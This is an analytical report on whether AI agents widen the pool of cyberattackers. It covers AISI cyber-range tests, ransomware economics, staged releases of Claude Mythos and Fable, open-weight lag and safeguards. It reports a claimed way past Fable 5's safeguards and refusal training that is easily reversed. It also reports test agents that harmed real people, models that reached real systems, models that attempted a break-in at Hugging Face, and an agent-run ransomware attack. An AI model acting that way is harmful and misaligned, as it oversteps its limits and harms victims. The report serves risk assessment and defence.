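Researchers often summarise progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. They measure length by estimating how long the task would take a human expert. AISI estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This measure matters for beginners because they can't help an agent that gets stuck. The longer the tasks an agent can finish alone, the less often it needs that help.

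AISI, the research non-profit METR and the AI safety firm Lyptus Research have each published data on how fast the horizon is growing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the Lyptus figures, which come from testing that involved ten professional security experts. The last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

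| Estimate | Kind of task | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, as of November 2025 | Security | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, late 2024 to February 2026 | Security | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, since late 2024 | Software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Security | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Security | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

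All the estimates show fast progress, and both AISI and Lyptus found that it had sped up. The estimates are less precise than they look, partly because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Leaving out any one model only moves AISI's 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the sample is small. AISI also let models process only a fortieth as much text on each task as it allowed on the ranges, which makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do.

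The method then stopped working because the models could solve even the longest tasks. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit, so its horizon could be anywhere from slightly to many times longer than 12 hours. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 clearly beat the earlier trend, but it can't tell whether they began a faster one. After that, harder networks were a better guide to progress.

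### Better-protected networks

"The Last Ones" was an easy target because AISI had planted a route through it for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, without planting a way in, and had the NCSC review the design.

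GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer.

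AISI gave the models only a goal. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. For beginners, this matters as much as the models' success, because script kiddies could use only tools that more skilled people had already written, while these models could produce new ones for a user who would not understand them.

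AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the result does not show what a member of the public could get from the released model. The network was small, had no real users or cloud services, and lacked some protections a real network might have. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the models, and describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

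The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a different test in the summer of 2026, before it had access to either Astra model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how 18 American and Chinese models tried to take over a defended company network without any supporting software. Only Claude Mythos broke in from outside without a password. Three others took full control when they started with more help.

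Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, but it rivalled Mythos after Booz Allen gave it a "harness", software that connects a model to tools and keeps it on task. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation seriously understates the risk. This matters for unskilled attackers because one skilled person can build a harness that thousands of others can use. However, in a competition run by Tang and colleagues, no harness made a weak model do well.

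Models still fail at some tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware without planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges graded easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "elite" grade. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each of the three lower grades. A beginner's agent would therefore fail against many well-made products, but it can look for a target with a weakness it can exploit.

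### What the tests leave out

None of AISI's published ranges had a security team that watched the network and responded. Zero Energy had automatic protective software, but nobody investigated its alerts or shut the attacker out. A skilled defender might notice odd activity during a 15-hour attack and disconnect the affected machines. The best evidence on this comes from Booz Allen, which says coordinated defences against AI cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The firm sells a product for this, so the number needs independent confirmation. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but note that such tests cost much more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

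"The Last Ones" also did not penalize models for setting off alarms. If an attack succeeds three times in ten and each attempt is independent, somebody who can try five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts the victim, who then fixes the weakness, the chance stays at 30%. This difference matters most to an attacker who wants to break into one particular hospital or power company. A criminal who will accept any victim can move on to another and loses little by being noticed, unless the police investigate.

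The ranges are weaker evidence about getting into a network in the first place. "The Last Ones" starts with the attacker already inside, and Zero Energy partly did so by mistake. Thesis9 reports that AISI's next version will test starting inside and starting outside separately. Many real attackers get in by deceiving somebody, which is hard to test safely. AISI reported in August 2026 that agents with internet access in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened control of internet access before resuming most of them. Zero Energy ran without internet access.

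Some accidents suggest that breaking into a system may not be the hardest part of an attack. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases through basic methods such as using passwords left exposed. These incidents show that an agent can exploit the same carelessness that RAND's specialists thought amateurs could already exploit without AI. They don't give a success rate, because nobody counted the systems that the models failed to enter.

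In every test, the researchers also chose the target and the goal. A real attacker has to find an organisation that is vulnerable and worth attacking. An agent could search for vulnerable ones, but a beginner may not know which data a company would pay to recover, or which machine a hospital can't do without. Zero Energy ended when the model gained administrative control of the research network. An extortionist who got that far would still need to make the victim pay and collect the money without being caught.

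## Ransomware for hire and the limits other than skill

Long before AI agents existed, criminals learned how to make victims pay, mainly by dividing up the work. This also reduced how much each of them needed to know. By 2020, people who couldn't write ransomware were renting it from its developers. Ransomware rental is the closest precedent for what AI might do, and by the end of 2022 researchers had a record of it that they could measure.

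### How the trade works

In ransomware-as-a-service, developers rent their software to "affiliates" for a fee or a share of the proceeds, as Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, explained. The affiliates choose a victim, break in and lock the data. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) explains that they typically negotiate the ransom too. The developers' side maintains the software, processes the payments and runs a "leak site", where the gang threatens to publish stolen data if the victim doesn't pay.

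Other specialists sell their services to both. Access brokers break into networks and sell the way in, and launderers turn cryptocurrency into money the gang can spend. Microsoft (2022) observed that a single break-in often involves several criminals at different stages, and that ransomware for hire had attracted a wider range of criminals regardless of technical expertise. LockBit was the most widely used ransomware of 2022, and CISA (2023) attributes its success partly to a point-and-click control panel that people with less technical skill could use.

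Affiliates usually keep most of the ransom. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of ransom payments, found that affiliates of LockBit and another gang, DarkSide, typically kept over 80%, and that their percentage tended to rise with the size of the ransom. DarkSide's developers took 25% of most ransoms and 10% of those above $5 million. The Record's *Darkside gang estimated to have made over 90 million from ransomware attacks* puts the developers' total earnings at about $15.5 million.

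These shares give some idea of which work was scarce. At these two gangs, the people who wrote the software got a quarter or less. Access was also cheap. BeInCrypto reports an estimate that access brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, which is little compared with what ransomware brought in. Most of the money went to the people who used that access to take control of the network and get a payment. Some of it rewarded risk-taking and negotiation, so the split doesn't measure the value of technical skill. But it suggests that renting ransomware replaced only part of the skill an attack required.

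### Growth and larger victims

The first leak site appeared in 2019, and Gray and colleagues count about 80 groups that had set one up by the time they wrote. In 2022 Microsoft was tracking more than 35 ransomware families and 250 groups, some of them working for states, according to SC Media's *Microsoft sheds light on RaaS operations*.

The best figures on payments come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Its head of cyber threat intelligence presented many of them to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Koven* (2022). The totals rise after publication because Chainalysis finds more addresses that belong to ransomware gangs.

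| Year | Ransoms, early count | Ransoms, later count | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 2020 | $350 million | $694 million | $88,000 | $4,000 |
| 2021 | $602 million | $983 million | $121,000 | $6,000 |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million | – | – |

The average payment grew nearly fivefold in two years, while the median only slightly more than doubled. Most victims were still small, but some gangs had turned to large organisations that could pay millions, a strategy known as "big game hunting". Koven says that rented infrastructure, stolen passwords and access bought from brokers helped make this possible. Dividing the totals in her testimony by the averages gives roughly 7,900 payments in 2020 and 5,900 in 2021. If that is right, bigger ransoms kept revenue up even though fewer victims paid. In the SaferAI study's terms, this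 was mostly target uplift.

Payments then fell in 2022. TechSpot's *Ransomware victims are finally refusing to pay up* reports that 76% of victims paid in 2019 and 41% in 2022. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* also mentions a drop in attacks, the war in Ukraine and police action against the Hive gang. In 2023, payments rose to a record $1.1 billion.

The number of people who took part is harder to estimate, but Communicate Online's *Chainalysis Report* quotes Chainalysis's view that it was "likely quite small". Single cryptocurrency wallets were receiving money from several strains of ransomware, so many "new" gangs were probably the same people under new names. Chainalysis therefore did not take the shorter active life of the average strain, which fell from 265 days in 2020 to 70 in 2022, as a sign of many newcomers.

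The record doesn't show how much lower skill requirements mattered on their own, because leak sites and larger targets arrived at about the same time. Easier payment may have mattered too. Koven describes a 1989 ransomware attack in which the attacker mailed 20,000 infected floppy disks and asked victims to send a cheque to a post office box in Panama. The first documented demands for cryptocurrency came in 2013. Koven denies that cryptocurrency causes ransomware, though her employer earns its revenue from the cryptocurrency industry. Cryptocurrency is at least a much more practical way to collect $4 million than a mailed cheque.

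### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note from DarkSide on an office computer, according to the chief executive's account in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021). The control room supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down in case the ransomware spread from the office network to the operational technology (OT) that ran it. By 6:10 a.m. the staff had shut down all 5,500 miles.

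According to the company, the attackers never reached the OT. Krebs on Security (2021) notes that several publications gave another reason for the shutdown, involving Colonial's billing. On either account, the attackers stopped the flow of fuel without tampering with the pumps or valves. They probably got in through an old remote-access account that nobody was supposed to be using. A month later, Blount still didn't know how they had obtained the password.

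Colonial could not easily run the pipeline by hand. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* reports that many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring. The executives decided that paying would be faster, and they paid about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million. Even so, the main lines began to return to service only on the evening of 12 May. Panic-buying made the shortage worse, and at its peak more than 15,000 petrol stations had no fuel. On 17 May, 11,667 were still empty, according to Claims Journal's *US Gas Stations Still Shut, Prices at 7-Year High on Slow Recovery* (2021).

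This case matters for unskilled attackers because causing physical disruption took no knowledge of industrial equipment. Attackers who lock a company's office computers may cause a shutdown they couldn't have carried out directly, if the company can't work without those computers or fears the attack will spread. But Colonial itself chose to stop, so it does not follow that most attacks on a utility's offices would cause a shutdown.

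The attack also went badly for the criminals. DarkSide told its affiliates on 14 May that somebody had seized its servers and money, and it disbanded. In June the Department of Justice announced that investigators had traced the ransom through bitcoin's public ledger and recovered 63.7 bitcoins, about 85% of the payment. An analysis by the tracing firm Elliptic, reproduced in Paladin Capital Group's *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate’s Share of the DarkSide Ransom*, concluded that this was most of the share belonging to the affiliate who carried out the attack.

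Three large criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware, and another gang, REvil, announced that affiliates would need its approval for their targets. But the deterrent effect was limited. A new forum for ransomware opened the same month, and ransom payments still set a record in 2021.

### What Conti's records reveal

Conti was the highest-earning ransomware gang of 2021, taking at least $200 million from victims by Chainalysis's count. In February 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal messages in response to Russia's invasion. Gray and colleagues studied 168,000 of them, from 463 user names, and traced the bitcoin addresses in the messages.

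Conti was in many ways run like an ordinary company, with a payroll, team leaders, expense claims and recruiters. It advertised on ordinary Russian job sites and misled some applicants about the work, and employees wondered why their employer had no name and paid them in cryptocurrency. The five people at the centre of the message traffic were all managers. Gray and colleagues conclude that the most important members were those who supervised the work, paid salaries and approved expenses.

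Technical labour was cheap by comparison. One manager's monthly budget listed 81 people for $146,294, about $1,800 each. It included 16 reverse engineers, who take software apart to find out how it works, at less than $1,500 each. The researchers traced $31 million of spending, at least 70% of it on salaries.

With a payroll this large, Conti relied on many people to keep its secrets. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate published its training materials. Members' pay was another weakness, because they sent much of it to exchanges that check customers' identities. The US later offered $10 million for information about the gang's members, and in February 2023 the US and Britain sanctioned seven people connected with the gang.

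The criminals' location protected them more than their precautions did. Koven estimates that about three quarters of ransomware revenue in 2021 went to strains very probably linked to Russia, and some strains are designed not to lock computers in Russia and its neighbours. An AI system can't give a newcomer in Manchester or Ohio the same protection from arrest.

Negotiation may be easier to automate. *Inside LockBit* (2025) analyses 51 leaked conversations between LockBit's affiliates and their victims and finds that the affiliates followed a stable routine. A language model could probably follow much of that routine, though it would still need to persuade victims that paying would get their data back.

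### Whether skill was already cheap

On this evidence, AI might not change much. People without technical skill could already rent software, buy access and hire programmers for less than $2,000 a month. Microsoft's *Extortion Economics* (2022) traced over 80% of ransomware attacks to common configuration errors, so many victims were not hard to break into. Yet when British police seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found only 194 affiliates. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million hobbyist-level attackers. If lack of skill had been the main thing holding them back, LockBit should have attracted far more of them, because it was designed for people with little skill.

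Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, make the most detailed case for this view. They argue that technical skill already mattered little in most cybercrime, which runs on ready-made scripts and services. In their account, criminal businesses are limited by the dull work of administration, customer management and getting the money out, all of which police and technology companies try to make harder.

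They tested the idea on a collection of posts from criminal forums. They identified 97,895 discussions about AI between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 closely, and then added a smaller sample running to July 2026. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and people who could already program benefited more. Newcomers also valued the company of other hackers, which a chatbot didn't replace. AI coding became normal on the forums in 2026, but a typical complaint was from someone who had finished a project with AI and then couldn't make money from it.

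The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about closed gangs. Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI had transformed the trade, they would expect to see people selling tools and guides on the forums, and they found hardly any. This is a reasonable test for chatbots and scripts, which people swap and discuss. It is a weaker test for agents, because somebody whose agent does the whole job has less reason to ask for help on a forum and so may never appear in the data.

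LockBit's own history also suggests that skill was not as cheap as the argument implies. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024), from the British police body that led the operation, gives a breakdown of the 194 affiliates:

| How far they got | Affiliates |
|---|---|
| Never built an attack | 46 |
| Built an attack but never negotiated | 29 |
| Negotiated but apparently received no ransom | 39 |
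| Apparently received at least one ransom | 80 |

So up to 114 affiliates, or 59%, paid thousands to join and earned nothing. Some may have joined too recently to finish an attack, but the figures are consistent with a business in which getting the software was easier than the rest of the work. The 75 who never reached a negotiation may have lacked the skill to break in, or they may have become too afraid to go ahead. Better hacking would not necessarily have helped the 39 who negotiated but were never paid. After the police operation, attacks appeared to come from less sophisticated affiliates and did less damage, although LockBit was working at reduced capacity by then.

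An AI agent could help the first 75 much more than rented ransomware did. In AISI's tests, agents that started inside a network took over the whole network, which affiliates had to do themselves. The claim that skill was already cheap to rent is strongest for writing ransomware and weakest for taking over the network, the middle stage of an attack.

### What renting costs the renter

Attackers who could rent skill still faced obstacles. An affiliate needed an introduction, an entry fee and often the right language. Conti's advertisements on one forum, for example, required Russian. Affiliates also had to trust criminals with their money, because most gangs collected the ransom and passed on the affiliate's share afterwards. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, says LockBit attracted affiliates partly by letting them receive the ransom first. In 2024 another gang, BlackCat, apparently disappeared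 with the proceeds of a large attack.

Attackers who rent ransomware also risk being identified through the people they rent from. The National Crime Agency took over the control panel that LockBit's affiliates used and obtained information about all 194 of them. BleepingComputer reports that the number of active affiliates then fell to 69 as they lost trust in the leadership. An undercover officer can pose as a ransomware seller, but someone who attacks alone with an AI agent on their own computer doesn't need a seller.

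An attacker who uses an agent instead of human accomplices therefore needs no introductions, doesn't have to share the ransom and doesn't risk an accomplice's grudge. Hughes and colleagues call the extreme case a "gang in a box", in which one person runs what used to be a whole criminal business. They regard it as hypothetical and expect that people would still have to do some of the work. They also point out that police may be able to monitor what users ask a company's chatbot, so an attacker who depends on one could still be exposed.

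An attacker who uses the agent still has to persuade victims to pay. The National Crime Agency found that LockBit's decryption tools sometimes failed after victims had paid, and that the gang did not routinely delete stolen data. If a famous gang was this unreliable, victims have even less reason to trust an unknown individual. A lone attacker must also collect and launder the money, and the Colonial affiliate's loss shows that a ransom can be lost after it is paid.

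The aftermath of the police operations gives some idea of how lone extortionists might behave. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands* reports that smaller groups and lone attackers partly replaced the big gangs in 2024, and that newcomers tended to target small and medium-sized businesses and demand smaller ransoms. This precedent suggests that AI would lead to many more attempts by people who want money and many more small victims, with most newcomers earning little or nothing. The largest ransoms would probably still go to organised groups.

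### Attackers who do not want money

An attacker who only wants to do damage doesn't need to launder money or negotiate. Koven says that some ransomware attacks appear to serve political aims and that researchers have found data-destroying programs disguised as ransomware. These cases mostly involve states, which already had the skill.

The rental trade was never much use to unskilled people with destructive motives, because gangs had a selfish reason to turn them away. A developer who lives on a share of the ransom earns nothing from an affiliate who doesn't demand one, and an attack that causes a national emergency may bring the police, as it did for DarkSide. But gangs did not reliably enforce their own rules when there was money to be made. Conti attacked Ireland's health service despite its policy against attacking healthcare, and LockBit announced that it had expelled an affiliate for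 attacking a children's hospital but let that person keep working with it.

An AI agent has no income to protect, so any refusal has to come from the model's training or from the company that runs it. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Script Kiddie Shortcut* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 that researchers believed was the first ransomware attack run entirely by an agent. The agent broke in through known weaknesses, locked a database and left a ransom note. But it had not saved the key that would unlock the data, and the payment address in the note was a placeholder, so nobody could have collected a ransom. The attack failed as extortion, but it would have worked for someone who wanted to destroy the data.

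The small number of LockBit affiliates is therefore poor evidence about how many people would attack for revenge, for a cause or for excitement. Fear of arrest still deters such people, unless they expect to escape or don't care. Hacktivists and thrill-seekers did little lasting damage with the ready-made tools they had before 2022, but those tools could not take over a network by themselves.

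## Who can get the most capable models

An AI agent that can take over a network adds to the number of capable attackers only if people who couldn't do this themselves can use it. Most people can use the leading models only with safeguards on, which AISI switched off for its hardest test. Vetted defenders can apply for versions that refuse fewer requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the best of these have been some months behind the best closed models.

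### Safeguards and their costs

A company that runs a model on its own computers can intervene against misuse at several points. It can train the model to decline harmful requests. In an example from OpenAI, the default version of GPT-5.5 won't write an exploit for a known vulnerability but offers to help the user check whether a system has it. The company can also add classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block those that look dangerous. And it can keep records, search them for signs of an attack and close the accounts involved.

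Some requests that look dangerous come from defenders, since a security tester may need an exploit to prove that a vulnerability matters. Cycode, a security company that uses Anthropic's models, says Anthropic handles this by letting verified users get permission for work that has both offensive and defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. It blocks all users from work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware.

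Legitimate users therefore lose time. In RAND's trial, half the participants with AI had requests refused, although they were only working on practice challenges. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked some defensive work one morning and that Anthropic approved the researcher for wider access that afternoon.

Refusals probably hinder beginners more than experts, who can do a blocked step themselves. Identity checks may also deter people who fear arrest, because they would have to give their real name to a company that has no reason to protect criminals.

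### The staged releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software would use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to soon reach people who would misuse them.

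The first group to get access was mostly technology companies. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available. Its safeguards redirected some requests to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic was deliberately cautious at launch and accepted that some legitimate security work would be redirected too.

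Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials believed somebody had found a way past the safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

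Anthropic also acknowledges in the statement that perfect safeguards are probably not possible at present. It aims to make any way past them either narrow or very hard to find, and to detect misuse quickly. For that reason it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which some customers dislike.

By August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 in a more limited form. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches. Customers never give Mythos instructions directly, so they have much less opportunity to use it for another purpose.

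In October, Anthropic opened direct access to Mythos models to a wider group. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
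| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised credential can reach the second level only if it has been in business for a year and employs at least two certified testers. The US government helps review applications for the third level. No level permits extortion, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that even approved users will sometimes find permitted work blocked.

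OpenAI has a similar system, Trusted Access for Cyber. In May, the company offered a less restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to The Decoder. OpenAI introduced a successor on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It trained the new model to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

### How large the Mythos advance was

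Restricting access to a model matters only if the model can do things that available models can't. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It assesses the model's ability to find vulnerabilities separately from its ability to build exploits for them, and reaches a different conclusion about each.

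The advance in building exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

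The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending.

One of the hardest tests was curl, widely used software that people and AI tools had already checked many times. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this kind of work were probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which vulnerabilities were serious.

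For unskilled attackers, the ability to build exploits matters more, because that is what they are least able to do themselves. Restricting access to Mythos Preview withheld a real advance, but by Epoch AI's figures the model was only four or five months ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public with safeguards.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI adds that users can often easily reverse the training that makes the model refuse. A new ability therefore stays behind safeguards for roughly as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones.

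Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. AISI did this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did the same for its successor, GLM-5.3, which came out in August, using Epoch AI's security index.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag |
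|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on whole networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI is less confident in its figure for whole networks because it has few such tests. Results from a separate benchmark are broadly similar. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model could solve any of its long attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving them in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed that summer.

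Anthropic's comparison suggests a shorter lag. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. Z.ai released the weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. Five to seven months seems a fair estimate of the lag.

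The lag also varies from model to model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step attack "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

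The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why Kimi K3 is behind at hacking. A US official has accused Moonshot AI of training it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, Kimi K3 could not have learned most of Fable's hacking ability from those answers, because Fable's safeguards would have kept it out of them. Safeguards on closed models would then also slow the progress of open models. But they can't slow it very much, since GLM-5.3 did far better than Kimi K3 at building exploits only a few weeks later.

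Closed models have since improved. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in every run. If open-weight models remain five to seven months behind, one could match that result between May and July 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned in the summer that open models might not repeat the largest recent jumps.

### How much time defenders gained

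Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later, after delaying them for about two weeks while it ran security checks. KrASIA reports that the company initially limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes these guardrails as temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs in place.

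How much time a defender had before the weights came out depended on when it got access to Mythos:

- The partners that joined in April had about 20 weeks.
- The power, water and healthcare organisations that joined in June had at most about 12.
- Business customers who got Mythos 5 through the scanning product in August had about a week.
- Individuals who had to wait for the October programme had no head start at all.

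Those who waited could still use publicly available models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's scanning product, then running on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8, helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Some of the large companies' work also helped others. A hospital, for example, benefits when Microsoft or Apple fixes software it uses.

But the hospital benefits only when it installs the fix. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and patching them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack six recent releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, after fixes were published but before they had reached users. A five-month head start is much more useful to a software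 company that can issue an update in days than to an organisation that takes a year to install one.

### Whether restriction helps defenders

Supporters of restricting access argue that even a few months' delay is worthwhile, because attackers need only one unpatched vulnerability and Glasswing's partners were fixing thousands. Epoch AI thinks that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, organisations would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

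Critics object to how early access is allocated. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the original project as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies, and Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations were in the programme in June, and attackers had to wait only until August.

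Open-weight models can also help defenders who don't qualify for restricted ones or can't send confidential data to an outside company. When OpenAI's models tried to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, according to The Decoder.

Another objection is that restricting access makes little difference to defenders or attackers. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. If so, small defenders lost less than critics say, but keeping Mythos from attackers also protected less than Anthropic hoped. This argument is weaker for exploiting vulnerabilities than for finding them, because Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploitation. It is also weaker for beginners than for experts, because beginners couldn't have used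 the alternatives as well.

GLM-5.3 offers a partial test. Before its release, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may understate the turbulence to come.

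The release of GLM-5.3 can't show what would have happened in April, though. By the time it came out, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities, so both Lambert and the supporters of restriction would have predicted a quiet September.

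## Attackers who have been caught using AI

AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks in three ways. Newcomers could carry out attacks that were beyond them before, existing criminals could work faster, and states could run more operations with the same staff. Only the first enlarges the pool of attackers, while the other two let existing attackers make more attempts or succeed more often.

Much of the evidence on whether AI is widening the pool of capable attackers comes from attackers who got caught. An AI company can read what people asked its models to do, and a security company can examine the systems that attackers broke into. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company, and a failed attack may never be investigated.

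### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. An account can get up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or possible consequences.

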